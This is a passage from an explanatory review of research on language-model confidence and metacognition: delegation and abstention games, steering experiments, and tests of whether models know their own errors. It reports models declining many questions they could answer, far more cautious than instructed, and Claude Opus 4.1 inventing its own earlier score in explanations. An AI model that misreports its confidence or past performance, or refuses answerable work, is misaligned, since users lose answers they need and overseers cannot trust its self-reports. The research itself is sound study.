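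The wording of the explanations strongly affected people's estimates, which were lower when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token-probability confidence. There, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had reason to doubt the model's. These models are old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but a fluent explanation still doesn't necessarily show how likely the answer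 is to be right.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

People and models should use the same confidence scale, but that scale may suit one group better than the other. Researchers could have both groups use a coarse scale and a fine one, and check whether the comparison gives the same result on both. They should also look at how often each respondent used each number before calculating any score. If nearly all the reports are 95, an average calibration error mostly measures calibration at 95.

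The labels at the ends of the scale also matter. On a four-choice question, a pure guess is right 25% of the time. A respondent who reads 0 as "no confidence at all" might reasonably rate a guess 0, while one who treats the scale as a probability would rate it 25. The first would look underconfident even if both knew the same amount. Asking for "the chance that your answer is correct, where a pure guess is 25%" would remove this ambiguity. The prompt shouldn't give the model a role such as "expert", since a role can change stated confidence without changing accuracy.

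People and models should both rate their confidence before answering, or both after. In Cacioli's study, models could decline a question or ask for a hint before answering, or withdraw their answer afterwards, and 12 of the 20 had inconsistent validity results depending on when they made the choice. Several withdrew many of their wrong answers but never declined or asked for a hint on questions they went on to get wrong. People and models should also have similar information when they rate. In Dai and Wang's maths task, the models wrote out a full solution first and could use it to judge their answer, so people would need their own working in front of them too.

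Finally, people and models both need to know the penalty for a wrong report. Steyvers and colleagues paid their participants a fixed amount, so accurate estimates earned them nothing extra. A payment based on the Brier score would reward honest reports, as Moore and Healy's payment rule did. People can receive real money under such a rule, whereas a model usually gets only a description of it in the prompt. Researchers would have to check that the description affects the model's reports, for example by also describing a rule that rewards exaggeration and seeing whether the model's stated confidence rises.

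## What happens when tests built for animals are given to language models?

Some recent models pass these tests, but usually by a small margin. When a model is allowed to decline a question or hand it to a teammate, it tends to do so when its confidence, measured by token probabilities, is low. But how often it declines depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Two studies also found that models largely ignore penalties for wrong answers when the prompt only states them.

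Researchers borrow animal tests because confident or doubtful talk is easy to imitate. Models learn from text in which many people say "I'm fairly sure" about one kind of question and "no idea" about another. A model could therefore write a plausible "60%" by predicting what a person would say, without estimating its own chance of being right. Imitating such talk can't explain the results of a test that counts only choices. But a model might still have learned which questions people tend to skip, so the test, as with monkeys, needs controls for public cues, which an outside observer could also use.

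### Two games

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces two games in which a model never has to say how sure it is. In the Delegate Game, the model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. Its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt starts with 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right.

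Suppose the teammate is right half the time, and the model has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. The team gets 50% right if the model always answers or always delegates, and 65% if it delegates only the questions it finds hard.

Ackerman tested 16 models from six companies, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The questions came from two sets, one of 447 graduate-level science questions and one of 500 obscure factual questions, and each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model first answered the questions as an ordinary test. Ackerman then checked whether the model delegated the questions it had got wrong more often than those it had got right.

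A model might also delegate questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, length, answer type and share of non-letter characters, as well as experts' difficulty ratings for the science questions. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these corrections, the correlation between getting a question right in the ordinary test and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3. Few models showed a reliable correlation on all four question sets, though newer models generally did better. Correctness is only a rough measure of confidence, because the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers only moderately well (AUROC2 between 0.5 and 0.75). When Ackerman instead compared the decisions with how widely those probabilities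 were spread over the options, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5.

Surface cues often predicted the delegation decisions as well or better, and nearly 30% of the cues that mattered were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better partner would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

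Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had been right every time, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. A preference this strong makes sensitivity hard to measure, as it does in an animal that dislikes risky bets.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the ordinary test again, and the prompt tells it that its previous answer was wrong, which may be untrue. The prompt asks for a different answer without showing the old one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models also change answers for no clear reason, a control prompt says only that the earlier response got lost. The score is:

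lift = (change rate in the game − change rate with the control) / (1 − change rate with the control)

A model that changes 20% of its answers with the control prompt and 60% in the game has a lift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is about the highest of any model. A model could also raise its change rate by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming more erratic. On both multiple-choice sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised change rates that none of these strategies explained. Models that did well at this game often did not do well at delegating.

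Ackerman also asked the models how likely they were to get each question right. In most cases, these ratings followed surface cues more closely, and token probabilities less closely, than the delegation decisions did. When the game's prompt left room for explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its own earlier score. It gave itself 22% in a reply where it delegated and 64% in one where it answered. Both results support judging models' confidence by their choices rather than by what they say.

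Ackerman concludes that the models' metacognitive abilities are real but limited, depend on context, and seem different in kind from people's. The comparison with people is the weakest part of this conclusion, because no people played either game.

### Declining a question

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, studies in four phases when language models decline to answer. Its main results cover GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

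In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, without yet being able to decline any. The researchers recorded the model's confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted to match accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. They then showed the model its own answer and asked it to state its confidence.

The second phase added "5" as an option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The researchers modelled the chance that a model would decline as:

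P(decline) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Confidence is the token-probability confidence from the first phase. Difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. With confidence as the only predictor, b₀ was 2.75 and b₁ was −4.87 for GPT-4o. By this formula, it declined about 69% of questions when it was 40% confident and about 16% when it was 90% confident. Adding difficulty barely improved the prediction. When the researchers also included the question's topic, its wording, and how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia, confidence still had about ten times the effect of any other predictor.

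| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined | Right when it chose to answer | b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | −4.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | −5.58 |
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | −5.46 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | −4.51 |

The last three coefficients come from models that include difficulty. The accuracies in the fourth column follow from the paper's counts of right, wrong and declined answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher accuracies for Gemma and Qwen, which don't match those counts.

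All four models were more accurate when they chose to answer, as Hampton's monkeys were, but Gemma's gain of two points could be due to chance. The models also declined many questions they could have answered. If GPT-4o was about as accurate in both phases on the questions it kept, it would have got roughly 60% of the declined ones right. The paper reports that GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was 77%, but the coefficients above give 56%. Including difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

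The third phase, run only on Gemma, tested whether confidence affects how often the model declines to answer. The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity on 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 where it only slightly did. They took the difference between the two average patterns and added it to, or subtracted it from, Gemma's activity on 500 other questions. Without this change, Gemma declined about 28% of the time. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

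This shows that the altered activity controls whether Gemma declines, but it is weaker evidence that the activity represents confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from "5", the option to decline, to the real answers. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it declined exactly when "5" was more probable than every real answer. A measure of that shift would therefore account for much of the effect whatever the push had changed.

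The evidence from the rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex was stronger than the evidence from Gemma, because the rats' average waiting time stayed the same. The push mainly changed how often Gemma declined, and a general change in its willingness to answer would have the same effect.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right, and to decline if the estimate fell below a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it declined half the time was roughly:

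threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction exactly, and whose private estimate matched its token probabilities, would have values of 1 and 0 instead of 1.80 and 97.6. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o declined half the time when the threshold was only 46%. That threshold was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. Confidence and the threshold affected GPT-4o's choices about equally, so it used both, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required.

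### Stated confidence and declining

Verbal confidence also predicted which questions the models would decline, though it was poor at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The pseudo-R² in the table measures how well each set of predictors explains which questions the models declined in the second phase. A value of 0 is no better than assuming a fixed rate of declining, and 1 is perfect prediction.

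| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2, token probability | 0.746 | 0.631 | 0.681 | 0.703 |
| AUROC2, verbal | 0.546 | 0.533 | 0.559 | 0.604 |
| Pseudo-R², question features only | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| Features and token probability | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Features and verbal | 0.148 | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Features and both | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.233 | 0.155 |

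Each kind of confidence improved the prediction for every model even when the other was already included. The same was true in the fourth phase, although verbal confidence added almost nothing for DeepSeek. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o's token probabilities an AUROC2 of 0.90 on the separate set of questions, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.)

The researchers suggest that the models evaluate their answers in a way that token probabilities don't fully capture, and that this evaluation affects both what they say and whether they decline. That would fit other evidence that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Alternatively, training may have made the models cautious about certain kinds of question, so they give lower ratings and decline more often on them. The controls for topic and wording don't rule this out, because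 they captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' meaning.

These results can be reconciled with *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, which found no relation between the quality of models' verbal confidence and the quality of their bets and withdrawals. The *Atlas* ranked 20 models against each other, while this study looked at individual questions within each model. A model can decline the questions it gives low confidence ratings and still be poor at both rating its confidence and choosing what to decline, if it gives those low ratings to questions it would have answered correctly.

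### The folded X in answer probabilities

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked for the folded-X pattern that appears in rats' waiting times and people's ratings. They measured the difference between the scores, called logits, that a model gives to two possible answers before converting them into probabilities. The sign of the difference determines the answer, and its size shows how strongly the model favours that answer. A difference of about 2.2, for example, means odds of nine to one. The researchers therefore measured token-probability confidence and did not ask the models how sure they were.

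The models judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. If the logit difference behaves like the noisy evidence in the statistical theory of confidence, it should have four signatures:

- The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
- The logit difference moves steadily from favouring one answer to favouring the other as the evidence does.
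- Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger difference are more often right.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the difference grows on correct answers and shrinks on errors.

The last two need something that varies while the strength of the evidence stays the same. A rat's perception of the same odour mixture varies from trial to trial, but these models produce the same logits every time they receive the same image. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images at each level of difficulty. In the contrast task, they kept the difference in contrast fixed and generated new random noise for each patch. In the circle task, they shifted each circle by up to six pixels. These irrelevant details changed the logits, much as internal noise changes the rat's perception.

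Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the slope of the logit difference against contrast difference was +8.08 on correct answers and −1.11 on errors. An extra 0.1 of contrast difference therefore more than doubled the odds the model assigned to its answer when it was right, and lowered them by about 10% when it was wrong.

Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results in the tasks the researchers analysed, except that Gemma 3's error line in the contrast task was flat. In the shape task, an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's own usual boundary between angular and round, because no objective boundary exists.

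Qwen also showed the folded X when it judged which of two cities had the larger population, a task much like the country task that Sanders and colleagues gave to people. It was right on only 61.8% of pairs. The slopes were +0.30 on correct answers and −0.15 on errors.

The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. The researchers blurred images by varying amounts and asked Qwen and Gemini whether certain objects were present, or whether two groups had equal numbers. The logit difference still helped predict which answers were right, even after accounting for the amount of blur. But on errors it stayed about level or rose slightly as the image got clearer.

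Kumaran and colleagues argue that this can't count for or against the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it affects the model's evidence. Another possible reason is that the poor quality of a blurred image is easy to see, and Rausch and Zehetleitner showed that the folded X depends on the chooser not knowing how strong the stimulus is.

The folded X is weaker evidence of self-monitoring in language models than in rats. Any system that chooses by the sign of a single noisy quantity will tend to show the pattern in the size of that quantity, and even a simple image classifier might show it. A rat's waiting is a separate action after the choice, so the rat has to carry information about the evidence from the choice to the wait.

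A further experiment with Qwen added such a separate action. The researchers showed Qwen its answer in the contrast task and told it to withdraw the answer unless it was at least 60% likely to be right. Qwen withdrew 87.7% of its answers. Those it kept were right 99.95% of the time, so it was extremely good at choosing answers that were safe to keep. But it applied the 60% threshold extremely badly, since 91.2% of the answers it withdrew were also right. The logit difference predicted its decisions better than the strength of the evidence did (AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80), as one would expect if the decisions drew on an internal signal.

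### What stands in for reward and cost

A thirsty rat that waits too long loses water it could have earned elsewhere, whereas a language model loses nothing by waiting, and the prompt is usually its only source of information about the stakes. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), the prompt lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has sample items in which the model chooses whether to bet, but the items name no stake.

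If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs λ points and declining scores zero, a model that wants the most points should answer only when:

chance of being right > λ / (1 + λ)

With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 10, only when it is more than 91% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on questions ranging from school mathematics to expert level. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the penalties were so high that they should have declined most questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "penalty-blind" when a prompt states the penalties.

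These failures don't necessarily mean that the models lack a usable sense of confidence. In the instructed-threshold experiment, the prompt stated the threshold, whereas a model facing a penalty has to work it out first. Models also respond to some descriptions of risk. Servajean and Servajean found that a warning about one of two answers usually moved their three models away from that answer. Those models still had to choose an answer, so they never had to decline, which many chat models may be reluctant to do.

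Training brings a model closer to the situation of a monkey, which learns the payoffs by experiencing them. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that models declined to answer at rates suited to the penalty once they had received actual rewards of +1, 0 and −λ during training. But the old objection to the animal tests then applies to the model too, since it may simply have learned which kinds of question it tends to lose points on.

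In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether 16 models use what they know about their own weaknesses. Wang identified each model's weak subjects, then gave it tasks that required skills from two subjects and let it use tools or ask for human review. The models went ahead on their own and failed on 60% of the parts that fell in their weak subjects. Telling them their own earlier scores didn't reliably help. When an outside program decided which parts they had to hand over, the rate fell to 14%. Much of that drop is built into the measure, because a part that the model hands over never counts as a failure, so the drop is less informative than the finding about scores.

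### Do the instructions create the behaviour?

Instructions affect how often a model declines. The threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and used the one that led Gemma to decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They also dropped a Llama model from the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. In the contrast experiment, Kumaran and colleagues chose the 60% threshold because Qwen kept nearly everything under looser instructions and withdrew nearly everything under stricter ones.

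Such choices are reasonable for studying how declining works. Researchers similarly adjust the size of a monkey's reward until the monkey uses both icons. But because of these choices, the experiments can't show how often models decline when unsure in ordinary use. The instructions are less likely to explain which questions a model declines, because every question came with the same prompt.

The warning that some questions had no correct answer causes another problem, because a model may decline after judging all four options wrong, which is a judgement about the question rather than about its own knowledge. The fourth phase avoids this only by asking the model in words to estimate its own confidence, which researchers cannot do with monkeys.

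Models' training text probably also includes articles on animal metacognition, which may describe these tests, and plenty of advice about skipping hard exam questions. Such text could lead a model to decline more often when a question looks hard, but it wouldn't help the model identify which obscure facts it has got wrong. Ackerman acknowledges that some models may have learned in training which subjects they are weak in, but thinks this is unlikely to fully explain their success, because models from several companies succeeded, including on obscure facts that developers have little reason to prepare them for.

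### Animal controls and their counterparts

Most of the controls from animal research have some counterpart in these experiments:

| Control with animals | Closest counterpart with models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare chosen tests with forced ones | The same questions with and without an option to decline | Four models more accurate when they chose to answer, one of them barely |
| Ask before the test appears | Choose to answer or delegate before producing an answer | Link with token probabilities remained but was weaker |
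| Ask after the answer | Keep or withdraw a finished answer | Qwen kept almost only right answers |
| Compare trials with the same stimulus | Different images with equal evidence | Logit difference still predicted accuracy |
| Change the stimuli or the task | Four question sets in the Delegate Game | Few models succeeded on all four |
| Silence a brain region | Push the model's internal activity | Gemma declined more or less often |

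Competition between responses is a particular concern in the second phase of the declining experiment, where "5" competed with the four real answers. If the model gives no real answer much probability, more may be left for "5", even if the model never assesses its own confidence. Ackerman's version of the Delegate Game in which the model first produces only its decision reduces this problem, and having the model withdraw a finished answer avoids it.

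The control in which subjects judge their memory before seeing the test is harder to copy with language models. Hampton's monkeys could do this because they had already studied a picture. A model has to see the question before it can judge whether it knows the answer, and the question may contain cues to its difficulty.

Hampton's example of the friend who can judge someone's knowledge from outside suggests another check. If a second model can predict from the question alone what the first will get wrong, the first model's decisions could rest on public cues. The declining experiment came close to running this check on Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, because its difficulty score measures how often GPT-4o got each question right. The three models' confidence still predicted which questions they declined after the researchers controlled for that score. However, the score comes from only one model,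 and a model built specifically to predict Gemma's mistakes might predict them better.

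## What does a model's stated confidence reflect?

A model's stated confidence reflects several things, and the strength of the evidence for its answer is often only a small part. In the most detailed experiment so far, verbal confidence predicted whether a model would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Training can make the reports much more accurate, but it does this partly by teaching the model to report how consistently it gives the same answer.

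A stated "80%" has four plausible sources, and each predicts something different:

| Source | What stated confidence should then do |
|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence for the answer | Follow token probabilities, and predict what the model does with an answer only as far as it predicts whether the answer is right |
| Readiness to commit to the answer | Predict whether the model stands by the answer better than whether the answer is right |
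| Visible features of the question | Be no more accurate than the guess of an outsider who sees only the question |
| Habits learned from human text or from training on ratings | Cluster on a few values, and shift with the wording of the prompt while the answer stays the same |

These sources can combine. A model might start with a confidence level based on the evidence, raise it because confident answers got better ratings in training, and lower it if the question looks like a chemistry question.

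### Stated confidence and token probabilities

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this research to Kadavath and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that language models could judge fairly accurately what they did and did not know. They took a model's judgement from the probability it assigned to tokens such as "True", or "IK" for "I know". Also in 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a percentage. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that models mostly overstate their confidence when asked for it, and that agreement among several sampled answers is a better guide.

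Stated confidence sometimes did better than the internal signals. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which stated scores were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. The paper also shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are the same.

In models that answer without reasoning first, token probabilities have usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbal confidence has. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a June 2026 study by Dharshan Kumaran, reports an AUROC2 of 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities in four such models, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal confidence. In reasoning models the advantage disappeared, and verbal confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. The reasoning has often already determined the answer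 before the model writes it down, so the probability of the final token is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

A model's confidence reports could be poor because the model has poor information about its answers, or because the reports don't convey the information it has. To tell which, researchers can compare the reports with an internal signal as well as with the correct answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the internal comparison for 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the score with the probability the model assigned to its answer.

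Across individual questions, the two measures of confidence had an average correlation of only 0.135, which would account for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was much higher, at 0.48, when the measures were averaged over whole tasks. A model that is surer on average by one measure therefore tends to be surer by the other, but this hardly helps someone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

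Some of the results suggest that stated confidence reflects learned habits. Models trained to follow instructions had a larger calibration error in their stated confidence than models with only next-token training (0.287 against 0.191). Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence in every case and weakened its link to token probabilities. Instructing models to report the network's own probabilities made no reliable difference. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of phrases such as "I'm sure" and "Wikipedia says", whose results also suggested that models' confidence scores imitate the language of their training text.

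The reports can still be useful despite the correlation of 0.135. If both measures are nearly always near the top of their scales, there is little variation to correlate, and Zhang and colleagues found higher correlations where stated confidence was more spread out. They also had gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times, then chose the final answer by vote. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%. Some of that gain may come from the different prompts, but the scores probably carried some useful information.

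Token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of evidence. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, the models' stated confidence agreed well with their token probabilities, although they often chose the wrong answer. Both measures may have reflected how familiar the words were.

In small models, stated confidence reflects almost none of the model's internal information about whether its answer is correct. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven such models on 524 trivia questions and found that token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in stated confidence. Yet *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes of the models' internal activity separated right from wrong answers on the same questions with an AUROC2 of 0.6 to 0.8.

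### When a model forms its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might already do so while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence while answering. They looked at the model's activity at the line break straight after its answer. The model reads text in order, so at that point it has not yet processed the request for a rating.

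When the researchers pushed this activity towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence, the later rating moved the same way. Making the same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the activity at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, and the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with equal ratings caused much less change. The line break therefore seems to hold a confidence signal that the model retrieves when it writes a rating.

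This signal also explained variation in the confidence ratings that token probabilities did not explain. Psychologists distinguish first-order accounts, in which confidence is based on the same evidence that produced the choice, from second-order accounts, in which a separate process evaluates the choice. Only a second-order process can detect an error after the choice, because it uses partly different information. Kumaran and colleagues take the extra variation as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But this experiment doesn't show that the extra variation is related to whether the answer is correct.

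### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

Kumaran's June 2026 study tests what the extra part is. The design resembles the waiting experiments with rats, but it measures confidence separately from the later choice. A model first answers a question, then rates its confidence in a separate step, before any mention of the later choice. It then sees its answer again and either shows it to an imaginary user or replaces it with "I don't know".

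The main tests used GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and a Qwen model without reasoning, on obscure factual questions and on hard science questions. The models rated their confidence once with phrases and once with a number from 0 to 100. For each model and question set, Kumaran calculated:

gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

| | Confidence in phrases | Confidence from 0 to 100 | Token probabilities |
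|---|---|---|---|
| Range of gaps | +0.05 to +0.26 | −0.05 to +0.25 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Median gap | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

Verbal confidence nearly always predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The same pattern appeared with a more neutral prompt and in four reasoning models on questions up to the level of leading experts. In the reasoning models, verbal confidence predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases, and the median gap was +0.16.

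A positive gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence reflects anything besides an attempt to judge correctness. Suppose a model's stated confidence is an honest but rough estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is below 70%. The estimate would then perfectly predict whether the model abstains, with an AUROC of 1, but might predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.65, leaving a gap of 0.35.

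Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that rises and falls with token probabilities, and tested what was left. The same procedure in reverse gave the part of token-probability confidence that verbal confidence doesn't share. The medians for confidence in phrases were:

| | AUROC for the later choice | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of verbal confidence | 0.64 | 0.49 |
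| Rest of token-probability confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of verbal confidence still predicted whether the model would commit, but its link to correctness fell to near chance. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit and isn't just a noisy estimate of being right. On this view, a noisy estimate would leave only random error, which should predict neither commitment nor correctness.

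That argument works only if the error affects the report but not the choice. Suppose token probabilities put two answers at 70%, but the model's own estimate is 90% for one and 50% for the other, purely through error. It will state 90% and commit to the first answer, but state 50% and abstain on the second. Subtracting the 70% leaves +20 and −20 points, which predict both choices but not correctness. A faulty estimate of correctness that guides both the rating and the choice would therefore also produce the pattern in the table.

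In some of the eight cases, the leftover confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A systematic misjudgement, such as trusting answers because they sound familiar, could cause this, but random error wouldn't. The results show that the leftover confidence isn't extra evidence about correctness, but they don't establish whether it is readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about being right.

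Gemma 4's internal activity gives some further support to the commitment account. A probe applied just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt offering a choice, predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some gap is to be expected, because the choice depends on the model's own activity, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

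The activity fell into two fairly distinct groups along the direction that predicted the choice. The smaller group held 15.7% of the answers, and the model abstained on 15.3%. This looks more like a decision already made than a graded estimate. However, a direction chosen to separate two groups can exaggerate the distance between them, particularly on the examples used to find it. Kumaran also pushed Gemma 4's activity along the part of the verbal-confidence direction not shared with token probabilities. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so this part affects the choice rather than just correlating with it.

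### Would people show the same pattern?

Kumaran points out that human studies have typically not compared how well the same confidence ratings predict a later choice and how well they predict correctness. These studies do show that confidence predicts later changes of mind, and that people adjust how carefully they work after a choice they felt unsure about.

People would probably show some gap too. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will rate that answer highly and also bet on it, so the rating predicts the bet but not whether the answer is correct. People's ratings may or may not also lose their link to correctness once researchers allow for the evidence. People have no token probabilities to subtract, so researchers would need a substitute, such as how often a person gives the same answer when asked again.

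Researchers could test whether people's confidence ratings also reflect commitment to their answers by asking both people and models to rate each answer and make a later choice about it. The result would affect how to use people as a benchmark. If people's ratings also strongly reflect commitment, a model could match their AUROC2 by being committed to its mistakes in the same way. If they don't, "80%" from a person and "80%" from a model measure partly different things, and a difference in AUROC2 wouldn't simply mean that one is better at judging its answers.

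### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

If a model's confidence draws on information that only the model has, the model should predict its own mistakes better than an outside predictor with the same public information. The outside predictor may be another model or a simple classifier given only the question. Researchers call this comparison a test of privileged access.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) is an influential version of this test, though it concerns behaviour in general rather than confidence. The researchers trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character it would write, and trained another model to predict the same properties of the first model's answers. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When further training changed a model's behaviour,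 its predictions changed too. But the method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

Llama might also have predicted itself better just because GPT-4o is a very different model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity between models, using 21 open models with no extra training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities from a model with the same design and training but a different random starting point.

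The evidence on correctness is also mixed. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each would answer a question correctly. When the predictor could see Llama's answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. When it saw only the question, Llama scored 77.6% and Qwen 78.2%. This second comparison is weak because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would score about the same.

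Past results helped more than self-prediction did. An 8-billion-parameter model predicted Llama3.1-8B's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.890 when trained on the records of eight models, and 0.857 when trained only on Llama's record. Xiao and colleagues point out that human forecasters also improve by keeping track of their past predictions.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that such tests can hide private information. The three models they studied were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs of one model's success also predict another's. On complete question sets, probes of a model's own activity did little or no better than probes of another model's. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes of a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in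 all nine comparisons, but none in mathematics.

This selection may exaggerate the advantage. On these questions the outside model is right exactly when the target model is wrong, so any sign that the outside model will succeed now predicts that the target model will fail. But this can reduce the probe's accuracy only if the outside model's activity carries information about its own success, which is what Ashuach and colleagues set out to show. Their result is therefore reasonable evidence that models have some private information about which facts they can recall, but it doesn't show that models use this information when they state a confidence such as "80%".

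Newer studies of other self-reports have also produced conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and found that neither model predicted the effects on its own answers better than the other model did.

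### How much comes from cues in the question?

Models, like people, may base their confidence on both public cues, such as how hard a question looks, and private ones, such as how easily an answer comes.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) shows how well public cues can predict a model's mistakes. In one common dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got nearly all questions on some topics right and nearly all on others wrong, so a classifier could predict its mistakes from the topic alone. The question's format also helps predict mistakes, since a guess is right half the time on a two-choice question but almost never on an open one.

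They propose to estimate the private part by subtraction:

contribution of private information ≈ score with all information − score with question cues only

If a predictor reaches an AUROC of 0.80 using all available information and 0.72 using question cues alone, about 0.08 would come from the model's own state. By this measure, existing methods for predicting a model's errors rely heavily on the question. But the subtraction counts information available from both sources as coming from the question. For example, a model may have a usable internal signal that it lacks chemistry knowledge, but the signal adds nothing to the score if the question's topic already reveals this.

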